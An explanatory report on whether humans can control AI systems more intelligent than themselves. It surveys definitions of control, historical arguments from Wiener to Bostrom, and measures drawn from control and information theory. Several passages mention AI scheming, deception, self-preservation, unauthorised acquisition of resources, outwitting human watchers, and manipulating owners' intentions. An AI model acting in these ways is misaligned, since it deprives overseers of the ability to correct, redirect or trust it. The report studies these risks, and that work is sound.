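# Control and Effect: Whether Humans Can Control Systems More Intelligent Than Themselves

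## The question and the terms it needs

Whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves is a central question of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers disagree about the answer, partly because "control", "intelligent" and "humans" can each mean several things.

Suppose an investor hands her savings to a program and tells it to make them grow without too much risk. The program forecasts markets far better than she can, and before long it can also predict which losses will make her panic and which wording of a proposal she will accept. She can close the account or forbid tobacco shares, and the program complies each time. Yet she consents to nearly everything it proposes, so it is unclear whether she or the program is deciding where her money goes. The same doubt arises for a firm whose directors approve plans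 that only its software can draw up, and for humanity if it one day directs systems that outthink all its experts. In each case the people have some effect on the system. Control is stronger than effect, and is roughly the ability to bring a system to a state one has chosen and keep it there.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), uses ancient Rome to illustrate the doubt that people can control something more intelligent than themselves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both clever enough to be useful and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener names no such slave, so this is a guess, and the master could still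 sell the philosopher, however clever he was.

### Agents, goals and predictive models

An agent is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes this as a loop. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's situation is, and the agent sends back an action. Formally, the agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on all the observations, rewards and actions so far. The definition does not depend on what the agent is made of, so a simple algorithm qualifies, as does a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

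Legg and Hutter point out that control engineers use the same scheme, under different names, for a controller and the plant it regulates. When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. Either the investor or her program can therefore be treated as the agent, and the scheme alone does not determine which of them is the controller.

A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues through its actions. Legg and Hutter reduce every goal to collecting as much reward as possible, with the environment determining what earns reward. They compare this with training an animal. The animal's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always wants treats, but by choosing what earns a treat, the trainer can give it the broader goal of performing almost any trick. An agent with no goal might still be intelligent in some abstract way, but nobody could observe that intelligence, and it would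 make no practical difference.

To collect reward, an agent has to foresee the results of its own actions and those of others, and whatever it uses to do this is its predictive model. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle, and she keeps both coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, exactly one head shows half the time, so a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads show 64% of the time and one head 32%. A player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two then earns an average of 64 cents a round, while a player who keeps guessing one earns 32. The first player's revised estimate of the coins is a very small predictive model.

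Past observations alone never single out one model. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add two, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent therefore needs another way to choose among the models that fit, and the usual choice is the simplest.

A useful model doesn't have to be complete either. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that models nothing does as well there as one that models everything. Complexity and difficulty differ, and a person may be able to get what she wants from a complicated system without understanding most of it.

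### Intelligence

After going through some 70 definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, Legg and Hutter settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that obeys computable probabilities and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Nobody can work out the sum exactly, because no procedure computes K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.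 *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats it as one candidate among several. Still, it gives "more intelligent" a clear meaning that applies to people, animals and machines.

Even if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the more intelligent party does not win by definition. The measure adds up performance over many environments, so the agent with the higher total can still do badly in the one that matters, such as one where somebody else can switch it off.

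Intelligence does not guarantee success in any particular case either. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins a note with each yes, so by the thirteenth any sensible player answers yes. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might answer no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The definition of intelligence therefore does not settle who controls whom, and the question would have no content if it did.

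### More intelligent at what, and than whom

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude learner that only records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

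Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, uses animals to make the same point that an agent can be superior in one domain and helpless in another. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and see how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

Some domains also limit how much intelligence can help. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, however intelligent they are, provided the contest stays on the board. As Arbital notes, a human opponent might be open to bribery or distraction, and a system that could use such means would have many more options than the board allows. The limit therefore depends largely on whether anyone can confine the system to the domain.

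A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that leading writers seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every agent can be ranked, and that they hardly discuss what intelligence is. The complaint is fair about loose talk of machines "smarter than us", but it has less force against superintelligence as defined here. When two agents each lead in some tasks, their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted, but an agent that leads in nearly all of them comes first on nearly any weighting.

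"Humans" also needs defining. It may mean one unaided person, an institution or civilisation as a whole. An institution has specialists, records, outside auditors and machines of its own. A chess program that beats every living player may still lose to a player who uses another chess program. For civilisation as a whole, Arbital uses a demanding standard called efficiency. A system is efficient relative to human civilisation if nobody, even with all that humanity knows, can predict a mistake it will make. Such a system could use any tactic a person can think of and would anticipate any that a person has thought of.

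The answer can depend on whose control is in question. A single user may have no control over a system that the company running it could quickly withdraw, and the company may lose control of a system that governments acting together could still shut down. People can also have control individually but not collectively. Drivers each steer their own cars but can still end up in a traffic jam that none of them chose. Similarly, each AI system might obey its owner while humanity has no say in what the systems bring about together.

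### How the question arose

Wiener first gave his warning in a lecture in December 1959. He argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, which led many to conclude that people would always be able to interfere with a machine. He cited a checkers program that learned from the record of earlier games and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener inferred that the programmer no longer had fully effective control of it. The loss of control was limited, however, since the programmer could presumably still have switched the machine off.

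Wiener's better argument concerned time. People steer by seeing what is happening and correcting it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about their position. An operator may have a working off switch and not know until too late that he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt in time should be sure he has given it the purpose he really wants. This argument applies to any machine that is fast enough, even if it is no more intelligent than its owner. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, *U.S. News & World Report* asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper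 hand. He agreed that there was a danger and attributed it essentially to people's intellectual laziness.

The statistician I. J. Good brought the case of a machine that really is more intelligent than people into the discussion in 1965, in a passage that Müller reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and he reasoned that it could design still better machines. It would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would depend on the machine for the method of controlling it, so the machine would have to be docile before they had that method.

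In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), published by the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate in philosophy, surveyed the options for control and found problems with nearly all of them. An owner could threaten to destroy a disobedient machine, but someone would have to watch it, and it could outsmart a human watcher. Turney likened using a second such machine as the watcher to trusting wolves to keep each other from the sheep. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans, leave the robot to interpret the word "human". Rewards work better than punishments, since it is easier to reward one right choice than to punish 99 wrong ones, but they make the owner like a drug dealer whose addict is much cleverer than he is. Turney also relayed a friend's suggestion to organise the machines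 into committees, because a committee is notoriously less intelligent than any of its members. The article is mostly a survey, with some humour, and does not settle the question, but later writers have returned to most of the options it lists.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the control problem. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Bostrom framed it as a principal-agent problem. In economics, such a problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not, as when a buyer sends someone else to look at houses. Bostrom found two such problems in building a superintelligence. The project's sponsors must get the engineers to do what the sponsors want, which is difficult in familiar ways. The engineers must then get the machine to do what the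 engineers want, and this second problem is the control problem proper. The methods he considered either limit what the machine can do or shape what it pursues. He held that people must apply them before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

Müller separates a narrow sense of the phrase from a wide one. In the narrow sense, the problem is how humans can remain in control of a superintelligent system. In the wide sense, it is how to make sure that such a system turns out well for them, which many people now call value alignment. Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other, since a machine might treat people kindly without being under their control, or might be under the perfect control of a tyrant. This report addresses the narrow problem. Müller is wary of the whole debate, which he thinks has religious undertones, but he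 grants that so large a risk justifies discussion even if it is very unlikely.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, AI systems were ahead of nearly everyone in some domains and unreliable in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, classed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the company's first public release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought this classification was to be expected. An OpenAI researcher said that the model surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged it very good at extremely hard problems but very bad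 at working out what its user wanted, and most of the reactions he had seen were negative. Factual recall was also uneven. On one test of it, the best model scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). None of this amounts to superintelligence, but a mathematician who has such a system work on a proof she could not have found herself is already directing something that outthinks her, at least in that domain.

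## Effect, influence and control

In *Looking for Control*, an essay on moral responsibility, Eichman (2005) imagines that the air he stirs while walking from his car to campus contributes to a hurricane that damages a town in Florida. He chose to walk, and the hurricane would not have formed without him. But he did not mean to cause it and could not have steered it toward another town.

An effect is any difference that one party's action makes to another, intended or not. Influence is an effect that tends in a direction the acting party wants, without a guarantee of the result. A charity that sends out leaflets has influence if they bring in more money than sending none would, even though it cannot tell who will give. Control is the ability to bring a system to any chosen state within a stated range and keep it there despite disturbance. A driver controls her car's position on the road because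 she can put it in either lane and hold it there in a crosswind.

Control always has a limited range. The driver controls her car even though she cannot make it fly. Eichman quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who calls control over an event unrestricted if it extends to everything the event depends on. Nobody has unrestricted control, because everything people do depends on their having been born, which they did not control. Zimmerman's restricted control requires only that a person can both bring about the event and prevent it. A claim that humans can or cannot control an AI system therefore means little until someone specifies which of the system's states it covers.

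Influence becomes control by degrees, as the results become more reliable and the range of results a person can choose from grows. Nobody can simply decide to be cheerful, but Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that a person who knows that jazz or a run in the forest tends to cheer her up can use it to control her mood indirectly. If the jazz works only on most days, she has little more than influence over her mood. Indirect control can also be very good. A passenger whose chauffeur is willing and able to follow instructions, Nyholm's other example, may determine the car's route as fully as if she were driving. A person who directs a highly capable AI system is usually in the passenger's position.

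### Rival definitions

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can put B into any state A wants, out of all those B can normally be in. The computer scientists Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy give a less demanding definition, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to reach the set of states that A desires. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* adopts their definition.

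Suppose a man with dynamite wants to bring down the boulders above a road. He controls the hillside under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, because he can get the state he desires, but not under Dennett's, because he could not put the boulders back or move them one at a time. Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition works well for a controller with one fixed purpose, but less well for people, who change their minds and then want to know whether they can still get something else.

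Dennett's definition also has a gap, because putting a thing into a state is easier than keeping it there. A child can push a swing to any height the ropes allow but can't make it stay there. Engineers care more about what happens over time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) cites a textbook formula in which the aim is to make an output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input. The definition of control above takes its range of states from Dennett and its resistance to disturbance from the engineers.

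Chin and colleagues define control without referring to a thing that is controlled. A party is in control if it can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and can then reach them reliably. A farmer who cannot cook stays hungry however good his harvest is, so they think control is mainly about getting what one wants, and only secondarily about commanding other things. Their conditions exclude three cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. A lottery winner was not in control, because she could not reliably win again. Wishing for faster-than-light travel is not control either, because the goal is unrealistic.

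Chin and colleagues' sense of control is very different from Dennett's. A diner at a good restaurant reliably gets the supper she wants, so Chin and colleagues would count her as being in control of her supper. But she has almost no control over the cook in Dennett's sense, and if he refused to make an omelette she could only go elsewhere. A shipowner who can send his fleet to any port but loses money wherever he sends it controls his ships in Dennett's sense, but in Chin and colleagues' sense he is not in control of the profit he bought them to make.

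Some fields define control by authority or procedure. In one military definition that Chin and colleagues quote, control is the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. A commander could have this authority and still lose every battle. At the other extreme, the social theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, not control it, because it responds according to its own logic. They recommend "attunement", or learning how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that, by their own definition, a person who can do this reliably enough to get what she wants is already in control. The reply is right, but it leaves open how often anyone can do this reliably. Where nobody can, Watson and Brezovec are describing influence correctly.

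These definitions do not explain how control differs physically from an ordinary push. *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, by the philosopher Jason Winning, takes up this question in biology. It borrows MacKay's 1964 answer that a controlling input determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A driver steers a car with a few fingers while the engine supplies the energy to move it, whereas a tow truck dragging the same car has to supply that energy itself. Winning adds that the change must depend systematically on the condition the controller detects. The man with the dynamite also releases far more energy than he puts in, but where the boulders land doesn't depend on anything he has measured. On this account a weak party can control a strong one, so physical weakness is no reason to expect that humans will lose control of machines, but this doesn't settle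 whether lower intelligence is a reason.

### The control loop

Causation and control are not the same, as Dennett (2019) argues in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but unlike a drone pilot, he cannot correct for a gust of wind after the shell has left the barrel.

The pilot has a feedback loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a state, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the gap. Ellen, whose work draws on that of Forrest Landry, divides the control of an advanced AI into five steps: detecting, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting. A dam operator goes through all five. She reads the rain gauges and the upstream water level and enters the readings into a model of the river. She then simulates tomorrow's level with the gates shut, compares it with the height of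 the town's flood wall, and opens the gates if the water would rise above it. An hour later she reads the gauges again.

A thermostat doesn't need to model or simulate anything, because a room warms up soon after the heater comes on and an error of one degree does no harm. The dam operator cannot wait until the water reaches the wall, because opening the gates takes hours to have an effect. A controller depends more on foresight when its actions take longer to have an effect and its mistakes could do more harm.

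Each step can fail while the others work. Chin and colleagues, who group the steps into sensing, decision-making and intervention, mention indicators that lag behind events, decision-makers who cannot make up their minds, and actions that come at the wrong time. A loop without these faults still needs requisite variety, or enough different responses to match the disturbances. If more water comes down the river than the gates can release, the operator cannot prevent a flood, even with an accurate forecast.

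No control loop is complete, either. The operator has gauges in only some streams, and her model leaves out most of what the river does. These gaps are acceptable because she only has to keep the town from flooding. The issue is therefore whether the possible degree of control exceeds what is necessary.

Ellen describes a research programme aimed at proving that the possible degree of control falls short of the necessary degree for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that acts in many domains and can modify itself. This comparison is sensible, but its result depends heavily on how much control one thinks necessary. Ellen requires that AGI keep conditions on Earth within the range that humans need to survive, forever in theory and for over a thousand years in practice. No dam or government has met a standard like that, so failing it would not set AGI apart from other things people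 build, except that few of those could make the planet uninhabitable. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a faulty model next week needs much less control, and a proof about the next thousand years would not show that the company lacks it.

### Four tests and some hard cases

Four tests show how much control a party has over a system: whether it can choose the target, keep the system there despite disturbance, keep it there despite opposition, and change the target later.

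Nyholm uses a longer list. He asks whether a thing tracks a person's wishes, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and easily they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Understanding and monitoring usually help a party pass the four tests, but they don't amount to control. A volcanologist may understand and monitor a volcano better than anyone else without being able to control it.

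Opposition needs a separate test because an opponent responds to what the controller does. Unlike a storm, a pirate who sees the ship turn will turn too. Nyholm calls control robust when it survives a wide range of circumstances, and gives the example of a skilled driver who copes with bad weather and tiredness. That driver may still be unable to shake off somebody who is following her.

A thermostat with a strong enough heater keeps a room at 20 degrees even on cold nights or when doors are open. A person sets the temperature, the thermostat cannot change that setting, and anyone can turn the heating off by holding a lighter near the sensor. The thermostat therefore passes only the test of disturbance. People may call the setting its goal, but Winning points out that a causal tendency to move toward the setting is enough to explain its behavior. He contrasts this fixed response with open-ended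 control, in which the controller selects means because they are appropriate. An open-ended heating system might draw the curtains, order fuel or persuade the family to wear sweaters. The householder would still choose the temperature, but she could no longer list in advance what might follow from her choice.

A hostage-taker has nearly complete control over where his hostage sits and when she eats. He has much less control over the government, though he has strong influence over it for a few days. He can choose a target by naming a ransom and change it by raising the ransom, but the government can refuse, or prepare a rescue while it negotiates. His plan may also fail without anyone opposing him, if a guard panics or the hostage falls ill. And if he carries out his threat, he loses his leverage.

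The voter is a harder case because everyone agrees that voting matters. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) analyses control as difference-making. A person controls whether she raises her arm because she would not raise it without intending to, and would also raise it in other similar circumstances if she intended to. In a large election, the same candidate almost always wins however one person votes, so a voter's intention makes no difference to the result. She has a very small influence on the result but no control over it. The electorate as a whole can choose the winner and replace them at the next election, but it can choose only from the people who stand, and between elections it can do little to hold the winner to the programme it voted for.

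A president whose only power is a veto that nobody can override may pass the test of opposition better than anyone else, since she can keep the law as it is even if the whole legislature opposes her. But she cannot bring about any other law, so she has only half of what Zimmerman requires for restricted control. Her veto also doesn't protect against disturbance. If she blocks every amendment to a minimum wage, inflation will still reduce its value. She can threaten to veto one bill unless the legislature passes another, but this gives her influence rather than control, since the legislature may prefer to have neither. A person whose only power over an AI system is to switch it off also has only a veto. If she acts in time, she can prevent what the system would have done, but she can't get it to do what she would have preferred.

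In 1935, Australian sugar scientists brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them and released the young, hoping they would eat the beetles that were damaging the sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but they multiplied, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. When Australians later wanted the toads gone, nobody could remove them. The toads did not need to be clever for any of this to happen. The scientists had a very large effect on the continent's wildlife, but they did not control the beetles, because they never reached their target of fewer beetles and so had nothing to hold against disturbance or opposition. They did not even have influence over the beetles, since the effect did not tend in the direction they wanted.

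### Machines, outcomes and changes of mind

Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of what people care about, though people often treat the two as the same. Air Canada lost control of what its chatbot told customers when the chatbot gave discounts that company policy did not allow, but the airline still ran its flights. People can also lose control of what they care about without losing control of an AI system. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions, all generated by AI. The AI systems may have done exactly what their users asked, but the courts and journals still lose control, without any machine gaining it.

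They conclude that people might keep control of the things they value without directly controlling AI systems, and that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Both conclusions follow from their definition of control, but it is very wide. Under it, a farmer who loses his crop to hail has lost some control, because he failed to reach a goal he could usually reach. The term therefore no longer distinguishes what worries people about advanced AI. Unlike hail, a capable system might resist people who try to regain control. But a narrower definition would miss the danger that humanity could have obedient machines and still be unable to secure its food supply.

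Eichman describes a man who puts a spoonful of white powder from a sugar bowl into his friend's coffee, not knowing that somebody has replaced the sugar with arsenic. The man was in control of putting white powder into the cup, but Eichman thinks it plausible that he was not in control of putting in arsenic. A director who signs a plan that only the company's software understands is in a similar position. She controls whether the plan goes ahead, but her control over its consequences depends on how far she could have recognised them beforehand.

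A system that happens to do what people want also differs from one they could redirect if they changed their minds. A river that floods the fields each spring may suit farmers as well as an irrigation canal does, but if they switch to a crop that cannot stand wet roots, only the canal has a gate they can close. Similarly, a machine's goals may match what its owners want today. Nobody can tell by watching whether the machine is following the owners' wishes or merely has the same goals until the owners ask for something else.

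Difference-making captures most of this. It tests whether the machine would have done something different if its owners had intended something different. But a machine could pass that test without giving its owners control, by changing what they intend. Whatever it did would then match their intentions, because it had produced those intentions. Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's related remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. He adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who would turn one into a puppet, and that this requires keeping one's thinking private. The investor whose program can predict which wording she will accept does not have that protection. Her consent may still be her own, but the constant match between her account and her instructions is not evidence that it is.

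### Whether control over another agent is good

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom, whereas most writers on AI assume that more control is better. Self-control is often good in itself, as is a violinist's control of her instrument. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, or represented one, its makers would face a dilemma, because it might be unsafe not to control the system and wrong to control it. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. He worries more about humanlike robots as symbols, since complete control over one would represent something deeply immoral. He advises against building them without a strong reason. He is more positive about systems that people can regard as extensions of their own agency. An army that controls its weapons, for example, exercises a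 kind of self-control.

He also repeats an example from Yampolskiy in which control is dangerous. A self-driving car that obeys every spoken order will stop in the middle of a highway if a passenger tells it to.

Chin and colleagues mention a reply by Vacek (2023), who thinks that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. Complete control would mean settling every detail of what a system does, and people use AI largely to avoid that. Considerable control over another person can also be acceptable, as when parents bring up their children or the head of a research project makes sure that its members do the work. Nyholm allows that control over a child can be good, so he and Vacek differ less than it first seems. Vacek's examples show that control isn't wrong merely because the controlled party is a person, but they don't settle the case of a machine that might be a person.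 A researcher took the job and can resign, and a child grows up, but an AI system under permanent control could neither resign nor outgrow it.

This dispute is about whether people should have control, and it gives no evidence about whether they can. Someone who agrees entirely with Nyholm still needs to know which kinds of control are available.

### Definitions of loss of control

Official and research definitions of "loss of control" mostly concern the AI system. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside human control. Somani and colleagues (2025) apply it to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Chin and colleagues rightly complain that these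 and other definitions they collected leave "control" itself undefined. This omission has practical consequences. If nobody can redirect an AI system but it does only what people like, it is outside human control under a definition that includes the ability to change the target, but not under one that requires only that people get what they want.

Stix and colleagues (2025) also found no definition that people could act on, and proposed sorting cases by severity and persistence. Severity concerns the outcomes people care about. Persistence is closer to the test of whether people can change the target later, since a loss they can quickly reverse lets them choose again. The airline's chatbot would score low on both. Sorting cases this way helps a government decide what to prepare for, but it does not identify who had control beforehand or what that control consisted of.

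Other work concentrates on systems that, unlike a faulty thermostat, work against their controllers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) list seven warning signs, including scheming, deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual loss of control that does not require any system to rebel, so monitoring only for scheming would not detect it. The economy, culture and states each come to depend less on people, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

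Lee (2021) argues that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. Whether he is right depends on the system and on the people. The user of a commercial chatbot never chose what its makers trained it to do and could not have stopped them from changing it. But the company that runs the chatbot can retrain it or shut it down, so the company does have control that it could lose.

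## How much control a party has: measures from control theory and information theory

Suppose one heater warms a bedroom and a kitchen, and its only knob sends the same amount of heat to each. The householder can make either room warmer, so she has influence over both, but she cannot set the two temperatures separately. Control theory (the mathematics of steering systems) and information theory (the mathematics of sending signals) give exact ways to measure how much control she has.

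### Which states a controller can reach

Let x1 and x2 be the number of degrees by which the bedroom and the kitchen are warmer than the air outside. Every hour each room loses half of this warmth, and the heater adds u degrees to both. The temperatures an hour later are:

x1′ = ½·x1 + u

x2′ = ½·x2 + u

Subtracting one equation from the other removes u, and the difference between the rooms halves every hour. If the bedroom starts at 16 and the kitchen at 8, the difference is 8 now, 4 after one hour and 2 after two, however she sets the knob.

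Adding the equations, however, gives s′ = ½·s + 2u for the sum s, so she can set the sum to any value within an hour. To raise it from 24 to 40, she sets u to 14, which takes the rooms to 22 and 18. To keep it at 40, she then sets u to 10 every hour, while the two rooms drift toward 20 each. She can therefore fully control the average temperature but cannot affect the difference between the rooms.

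The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced a general test for this around 1960. He called a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. The test uses a matrix A, which describes what the system does by itself, and a matrix B, which describes what the input does. Here B is (1, 1), because the heater warms both rooms equally, and AB is (½, ½), which is what remains of that warming an hour later. The matrix [B, AB] has these as its columns, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which inputs can move the state. The second column is half the first, so the rank is 1. A system with two variables needs rank 2 to be controllable, so this one is not.

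Suppose the kitchen is draughtier and keeps only a quarter of its warmth each hour. AB becomes (½, ¼), the rank rises to 2, and she can use the same knob to bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures in two hours, provided the heater can also cool. Starting from 0 and 0, she reaches 22 and 18 by supplying 16 degrees in the first hour and 14 in the second. A controller may therefore need far fewer inputs than the system has parts, if the parts respond differently over time.

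Like Dennett's definition, Kalman's test covers reaching a state but not staying there. The draughty house passes the test, but the householder can't hold the temperatures she chose. An hour after the rooms reach 22 and 18 degrees, they have kept only 11 and 4.5 of those degrees, and no setting of the knob makes up the loss in both rooms.

Kalman's test also leaves out chance. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible next state, some input leads there with probability 1. They measure how far a system falls short of this using entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have an entropy of 3 bits. The degree of control is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains once the input is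 known.

We can measure in bits how far a customer's influence over a machine falls short of control. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, which customers press equally often. If the machine always delivers the right drink, the button determines 1 bit of the outcome. If it delivers the wrong drink one time in ten, the button determines only 0.53 bits, and if it picks the drink at random, the button determines 0 bits.

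### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), asked how well a controller can keep something steady when it has only a few possible responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) represented the problem as a table in which a disturbance determines the row, the controller chooses the column, and together they determine the outcome.

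A ferryman crosses a river with landing stages numbered from 0, upstream, to 8, downstream. The current has eight strengths, numbered 1 to 8. If he drifts, he lands at the stage with the same number as the current, and if he steers, he lands one stage further upstream.

| Current | Landing if he drifts | Landing if he steers | His best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | drift to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | steer to 1 |
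| 3 | 3 | 2 | drift to 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | steer to 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | drift to 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | steer to 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | drift to 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | steer to 7 |

His passengers would like him to land at the same stage every day, but he can't keep his landings to fewer than four stages. No stage appears twice in the same column, so each response can bring him to a given stage from only one current. With two responses, he can reach a given stage from at most two currents, so across all eight currents he must use at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 stages. If he could steer by anything from zero to seven stages, he would have eight responses and could land at stage 1 every day.

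This is the law of requisite variety. Measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, which for the ferryman is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision. For example, a floating boom that stopped every boat at stage 4 would halve the ferryman's problem.

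The law also has a form for disturbances that are not equally likely. With D for the disturbance, R for the response and O for the outcome, it reads:

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains when the disturbance is known. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that this term is zero if the controller always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. If the ferryman tosses a coin instead of looking at the river, the term is 1 bit and cancels the whole benefit of having two responses. Variety therefore helps only as far as the response depends on the disturbance. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

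The ferryman has to match only the number of disturbances that would spoil the outcome he cares about, and this may be far smaller than the complexity of the river. The river contains countless eddies, but he needs no response to any of them, because only eight differences in the current affect where he lands. Many writers have read more into the law than the table supports. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, reports a generalisation by Bar-Yam that an efficient controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If that were true in general, a simpler mind could not control a more complex one.

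Control also depends on when the controller gets its information. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* at first assumes that the controller responds before the outcome begins to take shape, as a mouse does when it sees the cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. But when someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the thermostat can react only after the water has begun to cool. Ashby showed that this "control by error" can never be perfect, because the steadier the temperature, the less information the thermostat gets about what is disturbing it. Usually this does no harm, since small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones. For example, an animal gets thirsty long before it dies of thirst. If the first error is fatal, however, the information comes too late, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines.

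### What observation is worth

Suppose a coin on a table is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a player who wants heads may leave it or turn it over. If she cannot see the coin, neither action helps, and the uncertainty about its final state stays at 1 bit. If she can see it, she turns it over when it shows tails, and the uncertainty falls to zero. The 1 bit of information she gained by looking let her remove 1 bit of uncertainty.

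In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that this exchange rate is the best any controller can get:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller with feedback removes from a system. ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, the number of bits that each gives about the other. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH(open) as the best result from any starting distribution, because an observation may reveal a situation in which a fixed action works unusually well.

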